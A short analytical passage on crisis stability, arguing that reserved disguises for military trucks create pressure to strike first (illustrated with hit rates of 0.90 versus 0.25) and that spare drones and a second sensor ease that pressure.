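Disguises held in reserve can also make a crisis more dangerous before any shots are fired. A side that expects the enemy to cover its trucks on the first day of a war can expect a hit rate of 0.90 if it attacks before the covers go on and 0.25 if it attacks afterwards, so the same number of drones would hit 3.6 times as many trucks in the earlier attack. When satellite images show soldiers unpacking covers, commanders may therefore feel pressure to strike at once, even if the other side is only taking precautions. Spare drones and a second sensor reduce that pressure, because an army that can still hit covered trucks loses less by waiting.
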